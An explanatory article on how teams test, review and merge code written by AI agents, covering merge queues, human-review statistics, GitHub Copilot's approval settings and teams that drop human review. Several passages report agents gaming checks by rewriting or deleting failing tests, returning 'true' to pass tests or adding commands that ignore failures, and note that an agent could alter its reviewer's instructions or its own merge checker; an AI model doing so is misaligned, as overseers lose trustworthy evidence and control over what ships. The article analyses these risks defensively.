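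Scion made storing and fetching code faster, but changes still had to be tested in combination. A merge queue can keep the combination from changing by locking the whole repository, which blocks every other merge until the current one finishes. @IT reports that this no longer worked with thousands of changes merging in parallel. At 30,000 merges a day, each could hold the lock for at most 2.9 seconds, which is too short to run a test suite.

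Anthropic now focuses on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts. People still review every change to Scion, but they check its intent instead of reading every line.

Testing after the merge is older than AI agents. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe it as typical in 2019 for companies whose developers all merged into one main branch. A change passed some tests on its own, merged, and then went through a much larger set. Uber built SubmitQueue to avoid this. Anthropic has returned to something similar, with agents doing the repairs and at a volume Uber's queue wasn't built for. Anthropic may also run shorter tests before the merge; @IT's account doesn't rule that out. The account gives no figures for how often the main branch breaks, how long it stays broken or how many of Claude's repairs fail, so it isn't enough to judge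 whether the arrangement works better than a queue.

Anthropic expects other companies to meet similar limits within 6 to 12 months. That seems early for most of them. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it uses its models on a scale other companies couldn't realistically afford. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), which promotes a competing design, reports that pushes across its customers grew 50% in a year. If merges grew at the same rate, a team with 70 a day would need almost nine years to reach the 2,500 a day that Anthropic had in May. A few teams may be growing much faster than this average, but they can measure their own queue before giving it up.

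### What it costs to find the fault later

Some small projects have stopped testing before the merge too. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* discusses the programmer Steve Yegge, who runs about forty agents on an online game. They produce around 175 commits a day, sometimes 250, and one build of the game takes half an hour. Yegge first tested commits in batches of ten, but the queue grew to 166. He now waits for about a hundred commits, merges 120 to 150 at once, and sends agents to repair whatever breaks.

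Yegge argues that a team can't test every commit separately once commits arrive faster than it can build them. Danjou agrees with the arithmetic. But even with one build at a time, Yegge could merge 480 commits a day in 48 batches of ten if every batch passed. His queue probably grew because so many batches failed, and merging without tests doesn't fix those failures.

Danjou objects that failures are harder to repair after the merge. Before the merge, each failure is tied to a particular change, and the agent that wrote it still has the goal and the plan in its context. After 150 commits have merged, a failing test isn't tied to any one of them, and the agents that wrote them have finished, so the repairing agents have to work out what 150 others were trying to do. Danjou sells merge queues, as he points out, and the improved queue he recommends doesn't exist yet. His objection is still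 a good one, although a parent process can weaken it by keeping each agent's brief and hand-over with the commit.

Teams usually find a faulty change by bisection. They test the version halfway through the list, then the version halfway through the half that must contain the fault, and so on. For 208 changes this takes up to eight test runs, or 80 minutes with ten-minute checks. At Anthropic's volume, about 1,670 more changes would merge in that time. With enough machines, a team can test all 208 versions at once and have the answer in ten minutes, but this uses about as much computing as a queue would have needed.

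Meanwhile, everyone who starts work from the main branch starts from broken code. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues add that a broken main branch delays releases, and that a company that needs to roll back can return only to the last working version, which may be old. Merging without checks is also a security risk. If an attacker tricks an agent into writing malicious code, every developer and agent who updates their copy receives it, and some of them will run it before the deployment tests begin.

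For the online shop, a merge queue is the better choice. A team with up to a few hundred changes a day can keep its main branch working if it tests changes in batches and its checks are reasonably fast. If the full test suite takes hours, the shop can run the quick tests and a search for leaked passwords before the merge, and the slow tests afterwards.

### Protect deployment instead of the merge

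If the important tests run after the merge, a change on the main branch is only a candidate for release. Deployment is then the step that needs protection, because that is when untested code could first reach customers.

The shop could set this up with a second branch called `release`. A script picks a version of the main branch, runs the full test suite on it, and moves `release` to that version if everything passes. The servers accept code only from `release`. The `release` branch gets the protection settings that main had before, and only the script's account can update it. Executing agents can't push to it, start a deployment, log in to the servers or edit the script.

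The evidence also has to move. A record that each change passed its own tests before merging says little about the version that customers get, so the script should store the following for every deployment:

- the ID of the deployed commit, with test results for exactly that commit
- every change since the previous deployment, with its author's account, its brief and any approval
- each failure found after the merge, and the commit that repaired it
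- the account that started the deployment.

A repair, like a resolved conflict, is new code, so it should go through the full test suite again, and through review if the original change needed it.

Even when tests run after the merge, a reviewer can still approve each change before it merges without holding up anyone else's merge. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August in which Claude looked for causes of slowness in Anthropic's chat service and wrote the fixes. People approved all of the more than 3,000 changes, over 200 a day, and Claude monitored each deployment.

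The team put risky changes behind feature flags, settings that switch a piece of code on or off without a new deployment, and released the riskiest to employees first. Anthropic reports that none of the changes caused an incident for customers or had to be withdrawn, though this is the company's own count. The project also dealt with speed, which gave Claude clear numbers to aim for, unlike the pricing of a split order. An automated check could then reject any later change that made the same code slower.

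Feature flags move the protected step again, this time to switching on the flag. If the shop deploys the new delivery calculation with its flag off, customers keep paying the old charge until someone switches the flag on. Permission to change the flag therefore matters as much as permission to deploy, and executing agents should have neither.

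## Have a person review and decide

Code can pass its tests and still do something the shop doesn't want, so a person should decide whether its behavior is what the shop wants, at least for code that charges customers. The approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has examined the change closely enough to notice a reason to reject it.

### Review one pull request

The executing agent has finished its fix for the double delivery charge and opened a pull request. According to the description, the checkout used to add a charge every time it saved an address. The new version adds one only if the order has none yet, and all tests pass. In simplified form, the change and its test look like this:

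```
def set_address(order, address):             # delivery.py
    order.address = address
    if order.delivery is None:               # new condition
        order.delivery = charge_for(address)

def test_corrected_address():                # test_delivery.py
    order = new_order("12 Hill Road")
    set_address(order, "21 Hill Road")
    assert order.delivery == 4.95
```

The developer who requested the fix asks a colleague to review it. The colleague reads the brief before the agent's description so that she forms her own idea of what the change should do. The brief requires one delivery charge per order and unchanged prices for orders with a single address. The diff changes only the delivery code and its tests, so the agent hasn't added anything unrequested.

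Next she tests the agent's claim that repeated address saves cause the double delivery charges. The diff can't confirm this because it contains only what the agent chose to change, so she searches last month's orders and finds 31 double charges. All 31 customers had changed their address at checkout, which fits the agent's explanation. If five of them had only changed a quantity, the fix would have left some customers paying twice.

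Then she looks for cases the tests don't cover. The agent's test corrects a house number, so both addresses are in the same price area. The shop charges $4.95 for the mainland and $9.95 for the islands. She places a test order with a mainland address and changes it to an island address. The charge stays at $4.95 because the new condition keeps whichever charge came first. The tests pass and the customer pays once, as the brief required, but the shop loses $5 on every such order.

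She requests changes and describes this case, including the charge she expected. The agent can turn that description into a test, whereas "please check the address logic" wouldn't tell it what to fix. It pushes a correction and a test with an island address. She reads the new commits, repeats her test order and approves that revision with the comment "31 double charges in the order records match this cause. Tried mainland to island." Including the second round, the review might take 25 minutes, and she spends most of that time on work other than reading the diff.

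She can do this because the change is only 40 lines long. If the agent had also reorganised the checkout and the pull request ran to 1,400 lines in 30 files, she could still click "approve", but she wouldn't know what she was accepting. She should send it back and ask for the delivery fix alone, even if she hasn't found a fault. As a practical limit, she should approve a change only if she could explain to a colleague what it does to a customer's order.

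Tests would miss many of the reasons reviewers reject agents' work. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) read 60 agent-written pull requests, half of which had merged. In all 30 merged cases, a reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent responded with targeted revisions. Of the 30 that failed to merge, 10 failed over a disagreement about design, 7 because the solution was incomplete, and only 2 mainly because of incorrect code or failing automated tests. Nachuma and Zibran selected part of the sample deliberately, so these shares may not hold for agents' pull requests in general.

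*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests and found neither a feedback loop nor commits by a reviewer in 79.1% of them.

### Who reviews and merges in public repositories

Automated accounts executed only 0.24% of the merges in Chung and Hassan's sample, while Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters had merged more than three-quarters of the agents' merged pull requests themselves. Both studies used the public AIDev dataset, and they can both be right because a merge from a non-automated account wasn't necessarily made by a person.

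| What happened | Chung and Hassan's count | Yoshioka and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| A developer opens the agent's work from her own account and merges it | Human merge | Merged by the submitter |
| An agent opens and merges it with the developer's login | Human merge | Merged by the submitter |
| An agent's account opens it and a developer merges it | Human merge | Merged by another account |
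| An agent's account opens it and a separate bot merges it | Automated merge | Merged by another account |

The first case is probably the most common. OpenAI's tools wrote about 70% of the pull requests in Chung and Hassan's sample, and nearly all of those had a first commit from a human account. We can't use either count to tell such merges from those an agent made with a developer's login.

How often people request a review depends on the tool. Chung and Hassan found that 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests entered a review phase, while 76.5% of those from OpenAI's tools went straight from the first work to an outcome. The review phase begins when someone requests a review, so it doesn't prove that anyone read the code. The repositories' own rules also matter. In 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool, the difference in review partly reversed.

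*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted recorded reviews on 33,596 agent-written pull requests, both merged and unmerged. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by agents, and 15.9% had at least one human participant. In repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Whether a person reviews a change therefore seems to depend more on the repository than on whether an agent or a human wrote it.

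The content of people's comments did differ. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests in those repositories were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Instructing an agent is useful, but it isn't the same as judging its work. Duma and colleagues can also undercount or overcount reviews, because they count a silent approval as no review, although the reviewer may have read every line, and count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as a human review.

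The share without review may have fallen since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share was close to 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who had examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The paper found that agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer, which they would not under GitHub's rule for Copilot.

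More recent counts are less encouraging. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a preview of an index of agent activity on public GitHub, covers repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars. Between 7 May and 5 June 2026, 55.7% of 230 merged agent-written pull requests had a human reviewer. Between 16 July and 14 August, 45.5% of 268 did. With samples this small, chance alone can easily move each figure by 6 points in either direction. The mix of agents also changed, because the later table added ZCode, which had a human-review rate of 13.3%.

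The rates for single agents are even less stable, since each is based on 120 pull requests or fewer. Claude Code's rate rose from 33.3% to 44.4% between the two periods, and Cursor's fell from 87.5% to 70.7%, but neither change should be read as a trend. Amplifying also used different repositories from Agarwal and colleagues, so the gap between their results doesn't show that review dropped sharply in the spring. A team can get a better answer from its own repository, where it knows who uses which account.

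### Count the hours before promising a review

If a team merges 70 pull requests a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 17.5 hours a day. Two people working eight-hour days couldn't finish them even if they did nothing else. Split evenly, each of the five people at the shop would spend three and a half hours a day on review.

The fifteen minutes is an assumption, and it may be too low for agents' work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If review time grows in proportion, the 17.5 hours becomes about 19.6.

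#### Honeycomb's 70 a day

A larger company can divide the reviews among more people. Honeycomb's busiest weekdays went from about 30 merges to about 74, and about 70 of its engineers have used AI for at least one commit. If they shared a day's 70 reviews evenly, each would do one, which would take a quarter of an hour. The average weekday in June 2026 had only 42 merges.

People don't share reviews evenly. A Honeycomb team describes a period when most of its work felt like an endless stream of reviews. Once one person was reviewing and another was producing code, they tended to stay in those roles, because the producer could pick up new tasks while waiting and the reviewer couldn't. Colleagues in the same time zone also reviewed each other's work faster than everyone else's.

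Honeycomb doesn't let machines approve changes. Its incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026. That is 2.9 times as many incidents, while it merged roughly 2.5 times as many changes. Human approval did not stop incidents from rising as the company merged more changes. Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits feature flags, limited permissions and barriers between components, as well as reviews, for this.

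Reviews at Honeycomb now matter more than before. Since April, a bot there has written some changes from start to finish after an engineer triggers it, and nobody sees the code until the review. In four weeks of June, the bot accounted for 70 merges, or 8.4% of the total.

#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests each per month, up from 21.2.

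If each developer reviewed as many changes as she wrote, 44 reviews of 15 minutes each would take her 11 hours a month, or about half an hour per working day. The company's developers probably had that much time. But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold while pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

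Applied to the growth in volume, He and colleagues' rounded shares give roughly the following result. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were 310 in April 2026:

| Human review | Before, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing in total, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month.

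The study by He and colleagues found no sign that more faults got through. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes didn't draw noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. But a fault that nobody has noticed doesn't lead to a revert, and the researchers warn that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Automated review had also grown from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, so automated checks may have caught faults that people no longer looked for.

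#### Three thousand approvals in two weeks

The 3,000 approvals in Anthropic's sprint to speed up its chat service would have taken 750 hours at 15 minutes each. Over ten working days, that is full-time work for more than nine people. Help Net Security doesn't report how many people approved changes or how long they spent. Ten people each reviewing for two hours a day would have had four minutes per change.

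Four minutes could be enough for some of this work. One fix, for a page that froze for about a second, was twenty lines long, and the team could measure whether it helped. The engineers also added nearly 200 feature flags in those two weeks, so they could switch off a risky change that a reviewer had misjudged. The sprint shows that people can approve changes at this rate under favourable conditions, but not that they could examine 300 changes a day to payment code.

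### Recognise an empty review

A review is meaningless if the reviewer would have approved the code whatever it contained. Reviewers seldom decide to work this way. In the worked example with 4 defects left in every 100 changes, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 96 times out of 100. She may not hear about the other 4 for months, so she may not notice that she has stopped reviewing.

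*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links having more to review than people can handle with fatigue and with shallow or skipped reviews. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues in which the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Agarwal and colleagues' own finding that unreviewed merges became rarer doesn't rule this out, because a team can start reviewing more changes while reviewing each one less thoroughly.

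Some signs are visible in the platform's records:

- **Approval within minutes.** The team can compare the size of the diff with the time between the latest push and the approval. If somebody approves 600 new lines after 90 seconds, she hasn't read them, unless she had followed the agent's work beforehand. The test works in one direction only, since an approval that arrives after three hours may have taken ten seconds.
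- **No comments.** Half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company got silent approvals even before the new target, so silence is normal. A reviewer who used to comment on every third change and now comments on none is a better warning.
- **Re-approval by habit.** When GitHub dismisses an approval because of a new commit, the reviewer should read what changed since she last approved. At Manji's startup, more than a quarter of these dismissals came from harmless updates to the branch. After enough of those, people may click "approve" again without looking, and miss the one update that rewrites the tax calculation.
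- **Very large diffs that pass as quickly as small ones.** If changes of 1,000 lines spend no longer in review than changes of 50, people probably aren't reading the large ones.

A long run of approvals is also suspicious. The engineer in the earlier example sends back about 12 of every 100 changes, including false alarms. If she keeps working the same way, the chance that she approves 50 in a row is 0.88^50, or about 0.2%. For 20 in a row it is about 8%, which could easily happen by chance. A team whose agents write better code should expect longer runs, so it should compare a reviewer with colleagues who see similar changes.

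None of these signs should become a target. If the shop requires a comment with each approval, reviewers will write one even when they have nothing to say. Duma and colleagues tried to separate remarks such as "lgtm" from real criticism and gave up, because the people labelling them often disagreed. It's more useful to ask the reviewer to name one thing she checked outside the diff. She could invent this too, but a colleague can repeat the test order and find out.

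### Give reviewers less to judge at once

The shop's agents can write smaller changes. Nachuma and Zibran found that larger agent-written pull requests merged less often, even after they accounted for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed the change. Yoshioka and colleagues also recommend dividing agents' work into smaller tasks, partly because long review discussions seem to be associated with problems. Each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for human-written pull requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agent-written ones.

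Both results are correlations about merging, and neither study measured whether reviewers find more defects in smaller changes. That still seems likely, since a person can keep 40 lines in mind but not 1,400. At He and colleagues' company, however, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

If an agent splits a reorganisation of the checkout into twenty pull requests, each may look sensible even though the overall design is bad. A person should therefore approve the plan before the agent starts, and each pull request should link to it. Smaller changes make reviews better but don't save reviewers much time, because the total amount of reading stays about the same.

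To manage the time that review takes, the shop can route changes by risk. Suppose that 10 of the 70 daily changes affect payments or customers' personal data. If reviewers spend 45 minutes on each of those and 10 minutes on each of the others, the total is still 17.5 hours, but the riskiest changes get three times as much time as they would under an equal split. Chung and Hassan suggest sorting changes by measures such as the number of lines or files. Size is easy to measure but can mislead, since a one-line change can introduce an error in the tax calculation. The shop should sort by what the code does, for example by listing the folders that handle money.

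There is little evidence for routing. Anthropic took extra precautions with the riskiest changes in its sprint, but nobody ran the same sprint without them for comparison. Some teams let review agents sort changes or approve the low-risk ones, but merge rates suggest that a review agent isn't a direct substitute for a person. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 68.4% of pull requests merged when only people had reviewed them, and 45.2% when only review agents had. Authors abandoned more of the pull requests that only agents had reviewed, so the difference may partly reflect how much anyone cared about the change.

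Finally, a team can limit what its agents submit. If each of the shop's five people can spare an hour a day for reviews, they can handle 20 changes a day at 15 minutes each. The parent process can then hold back further tasks until the queue shrinks. The agents will do less work than they could, but if they submitted 70 changes to people who can review 20, most would sit in a backlog or be approved without a real review.

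### Senior sign-off and the Amazon case

Requiring a senior engineer's approval gives the decision to someone who is more likely to notice what is missing. Earlier research reviewed by He and colleagues offers some support for this, finding that the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code is still concentrated among experienced developers. That doesn't show that mandatory approval prevents outages, and the best-known example isn't enough to establish whether it does.

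In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Financial Times then obtained internal documents about a meeting to discuss the incidents. Ars Technica's version of the story, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), quotes a briefing note that mentions a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors.

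The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers already need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Amazon denied having this requirement. The company also told her that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

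These accounts are hard to reconcile completely. According to Rogelberg's summary of the reporting, the meeting was going to introduce the sign-off as one of several new safeguards, so managers may have planned a rule that Amazon then dropped or applied more narrowly. The articles that announce the rule all rely on the same documents, so they don't corroborate one another. Amazon had an obvious interest in playing down the role of AI. None of these accounts includes figures on outages before and after a sign-off rule, so the case provides no evidence about whether the rule works.

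A team that wants to try senior sign-off should apply it to a short list of files. The shop could name its lead engineer as the only code owner for the files that handle payments and personal data. If those files had 10 changes a day and each took 45 minutes to review, she would spend seven and a half hours a day reviewing, so she would need a second qualified reviewer or fewer changes.

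## Decide which changes may merge without a person

A team can let some of the changes its people have no time to review merge after only a machine has reviewed them, instead of holding them back. GitHub has offered this as a setting since September 2026, so teams now have to decide which changes to leave to a review agent and what evidence would justify that.

### What the review agent's verdict counts for

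A review agent may be limited to commenting. It might point out that the delivery charge stays at $4.95 when a customer switches to an island address, and a person then decides what to do about it. If the agent can also approve changes, whether a person has to look at them depends on how many approvals the shop requires. If it requires two, the agent can give one and a colleague the other, but if it requires only one, the agent's approval is enough. An administrator should check that number before letting an agent approve anything.

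A team can also choose to drop human review for some files. The shop might let an agent approve corrections to the help pages on its own, while people still review changes to the checkout.

### Copilot's approvals

On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot code review could submit approvals that count towards a repository's required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators control it at three levels:

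| Level | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise (a group of organisations) | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn approvals on or off for all repositories, turn them on for some, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn approvals on or off, and choose the file paths Copilot may approve |

Once the feature is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule just as a colleague's would. The approval lapses when someone pushes a new commit. According to GitHub, Copilot then reviews the new version only if someone requests it or the repository is set to have every push reviewed. The feature is in public preview, so these details may change.

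The shop's settings would at first stop Copilot from clearing any change alone, because its code owners file gives every file to the five engineers and GitHub requires an owner's approval. To release the help pages, the shop has to take that folder away from its owners:

```
*         @shop/engineers
/help/
```

GitHub applies the last line in the CODEOWNERS file that matches a changed file, and a line with no name after the path leaves that folder without an owner. An administrator then lists the help folder as the only path Copilot may approve. If someone later extends that list by mistake, an engineer must still approve changes to payment code. For sensitive files, GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter rule that lets an administrator require two reviews from the security team for any change to the login code.

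Even on a short list of paths, Copilot's approval may not cover every changed file, because GitHub excludes some files from Copilot's reviews, including those that list the outside code a project uses. A one-line change to one of those lists can add a stranger's program to the shop's code, so a person needs to review it. Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch under review. A team can therefore test new instructions before merging them, but an executing agent can also rewrite the instructions Copilot uses to review its work. In the shop, the engineers own the instruction files, so a pull request that changes them would still need an engineer's approval.

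Independent review is harder to arrange. Five days before it announced approvals, GitHub (2026) began giving full reviews to pull requests from its own Copilot cloud agent, and dropped a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per review. GitHub warns that a developer who asks the cloud agent for a change can't give the required approval herself. Copilot code review may be able to give it, in which case one person and two products from the same vendor could put a change on the main branch. The shop should test this on a harmless pull request. Customers also can't choose the model that does the reviews, so they can't make sure it differs from the one that wrote the code.

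GitHub's advice is more cautious than its settings. According to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), GitHub recommended automated review in a guide published in May as a filter before human review, not a replacement for it. In its documentation for Copilot's reviews, GitHub still tells teams to add a human review.

### How many faults a review agent catches

Copilot has several AI reviewers check the same change separately, then combines their findings. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports GitHub's own estimates for the three versions it sells. The last column multiplies the median cost by the shop's 70 changes a day.

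| Version | Reviewers | Issues caught | Median time | Median cost | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, with a vote | 57% | 4 minutes | $0.19 | $13 |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | 4 minutes | $1.18 | $83 |
| Max | Eight from three models, plus one that checks | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 | $553 |

Even Max misses a third of the issues. The versions aren't strictly comparable, because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, and the other two on 1.4 million pull requests that included outside ones. At $83 a day, a review agent costs far less than 17.5 hours of staff time, so the shop can afford to have it comment on everything, but whether to let it approve changes is a separate decision.

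Lite publishes a finding only if enough of its four reviewers report the same issue. This filters out many false alarms, but it can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer found. When the reviewers are deciding whether to approve a change, it is safer to send it to a person if any of them objects.

Mixing models helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best set-up that used one model. Both set-ups had a budget of $3 per review, which the pair had to share. Two models that each caught 61.3% and missed bugs independently would together catch 1 − 0.387², or 85%. The shared budget makes that figure hard to reach, but some of the gap probably consists of bugs that both models miss.

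### How the Claude Code team divides the work

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that people do not review every line that goes into Claude Code. A code owner reviews every change to the core by hand, including changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. Anthropic's review agent comments on every pull request, and it now does the whole review for changes to the outer layers of the product.

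The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed every change. Once the review agent seemed to be catching every issue in certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, the team finds the pull requests that caused it, improves the review agent until it catches them, and adds them to a test set so that later versions don't get worse. The team has to run a new model on the whole test set before it replaces the old one.

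In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, wants people to review changes that need expert judgment. Specialists would review security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system, and a lawyer would judge legal risk. She expects which changes need human review to change as models improve.

The main worry is that Claude may miss the same problems when it reviews code as when it writes it. By July, an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in the team's chat channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests, so Claude often reviews its own code. "Catching 100% of the issues" can only mean the issues that somebody noticed. While people still reviewed the same files, they could notice what the agent had missed. Now that they have stopped, the team learns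 of a miss mainly when it causes an incident. Wu and Shihipar gave no figures on defects before and after the change, and Anthropic sells the tools they were describing. Their arrangement is still easier to defend than a rule adopted on principle, because the team compared the agent with human reviewers before removing them.

### Teams where nobody has to read the code

StrongDM does not allow people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, states the review rule as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". He traces the idea to late 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 began to make its work on long tasks steadily more correct instead of accumulating errors. On this view, the model should do the work of reading code.

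The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't a good enough substitute. An agent can rewrite a test to match its code, or write a function that always returns "true" because that passes the test. StrongDM therefore keeps many of its checks outside the codebase, where the writing agent can't see them. Each check is a scenario that describes something a user wants to do from start to finish, and a language model judges whether the software did it. The team tracks the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. It runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, because the real services would block or charge for that much traffic.

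One scenario for the shop could have a customer enter a mainland address, change it to an island one and pay $9.95. If somebody had thought of that scenario, it would have caught the fault that the colleague found by hand. So people still have to judge what the software should do, but they do it when they write the scenarios.

Willison (2026) notes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that this three-person team was building software to manage user permissions, about the last thing one would expect people to build from code nobody has read. User satisfaction is a weak measure of such software, because its worst failure is to give someone access they shouldn't have, and that person won't complain. The agents also built the imitation services from public documentation, so the imitations could share the agents' misunderstandings. The team reduced this risk by requiring the imitations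 to work with widely used client libraries. McCarthy gives no defect rate, so outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. It's also expensive, since he recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

OpenAI went nearly as far with an internal product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months in which the company's Codex agent wrote about a million lines of code and the team merged some 1,500 pull requests. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Agent reviewers check the work until they have no objections left, and agents often merge their own pull requests. Few checks block a merge, and when a test fails erratically, the team often just reruns it later. Automated rules about which parts of the code may depend on which replace some human review. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far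 more than people can attend to, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work.

That is true of an internal beta with a few hundred users, but the shop can't easily correct a month of wrong charges. Lopopolo himself says the approach would be irresponsible with a low volume of changes, that others shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody knows how such code will hold up over years. The engineers also spent every Friday, about eight hours each, cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to agents too. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, reviewing each one for 15 minutes would have taken about four and a half hours per engineer per week. But the average pull request contained nearly 670 lines, so 15 minutes would have been too short.

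The best practical argument against both arrangements comes from Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, who tried the same thing. He reports in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) that he ran a fully automated system for about four months while nobody looked at the code. It ended in a failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. Osmani calls the problem comprehension debt, the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands. This is one case at second hand, but a study of a few weeks would miss the problem he describes because the tests pass the whole time.

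### An agent that merges its own small changes

Bob is an autonomous agent that works mostly in its own repository and blogs under its own name. By March 2026, half of its working sessions ended with every task waiting for review by its creator, Erik. *Earning Merge Authority* (Bob, 2026) recounts that Erik replied "Continue" when Bob asked for permission to merge its own documentation, tests and build fixes (repairs to the automated test set-up).

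A script decides which pull requests can merge without a person. Bob must have written the change in its own repository, all automated checks must have passed, and the AI reviewer Greptile must have examined it. Every changed file must also match an allowed pattern, and none may be on a list of sensitive files, such as those containing Bob's instructions. The script merges qualifying pull requests within about ten minutes and logs them for Erik.

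Bob reports that the share of blocked sessions fell from 50% to 20%, with no bad merges. But the 20% comes from only ten sessions, roughly one day's work, and the post appeared on the day the permission took effect. If half of all sessions were still getting blocked, there would be a 5.5% chance of seeing two or fewer blocked in ten, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The rate had also been only 15–20% in January, before Bob could merge anything. And the share of blocked sessions doesn't measure whether the merged changes were correct.

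Six days later, the rules had changed. In *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026), changes to the build configuration and blog posts need Erik's review again, but changes to internal scripts no longer do. Reviewing the build configuration makes sense because, according to @IT's summary of GitHub's May guide, agents sometimes get a failing change through by deleting tests or adding a command that ignores failures. For the same reason, "only tests changed" is a poor definition of low risk. An agent that deletes a failing test has changed only tests, and the remaining ones pass. The shop could let new tests merge without a person but require human review for any edit or deletion of an existing test.

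Unless there is an exception, the newer rules may also let Bob merge changes to the merge checker, the program that decides what Bob may merge. The first change to pass through the whole process included a script from the merge checker's folder, and the checker classed that script as internal tooling. A person should approve every change to the gate, including the written policy.

The checker refuses uncertain cases, and that part of the design is worth copying. For a while it counted old review comments that Bob had already dealt with, so it rejected pull requests that were fine. Erik had to make some extra clicks because of that bug, but the opposite bug could have let a harmful change merge without anyone noticing.

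### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents should replace human reviewers almost everywhere. The paper draws on earlier studies and adds no new data. He points out that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours on review, and that research at Microsoft found reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep faults.

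He thinks agents make this worse. Their code looks plausible and passes its tests, so people approve it without real scrutiny, and the review queue grows as agents write code faster. Having people review agents' code therefore slows a team down while only appearing to make it safer. He argues that agents can do everything review is for, including explaining the code to colleagues, at lower cost. His proposal is milder than his title, because he would still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

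Monperrus is probably right about empty approvals. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals rose much faster than reviews with comments. But poor human review doesn't make agents good reviewers. Monperrus relies partly on agents' success on SWE-bench, but METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed that benchmark's tests. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning they give the same answer every time, but GitHub runs one model several times because separate runs find different bugs.

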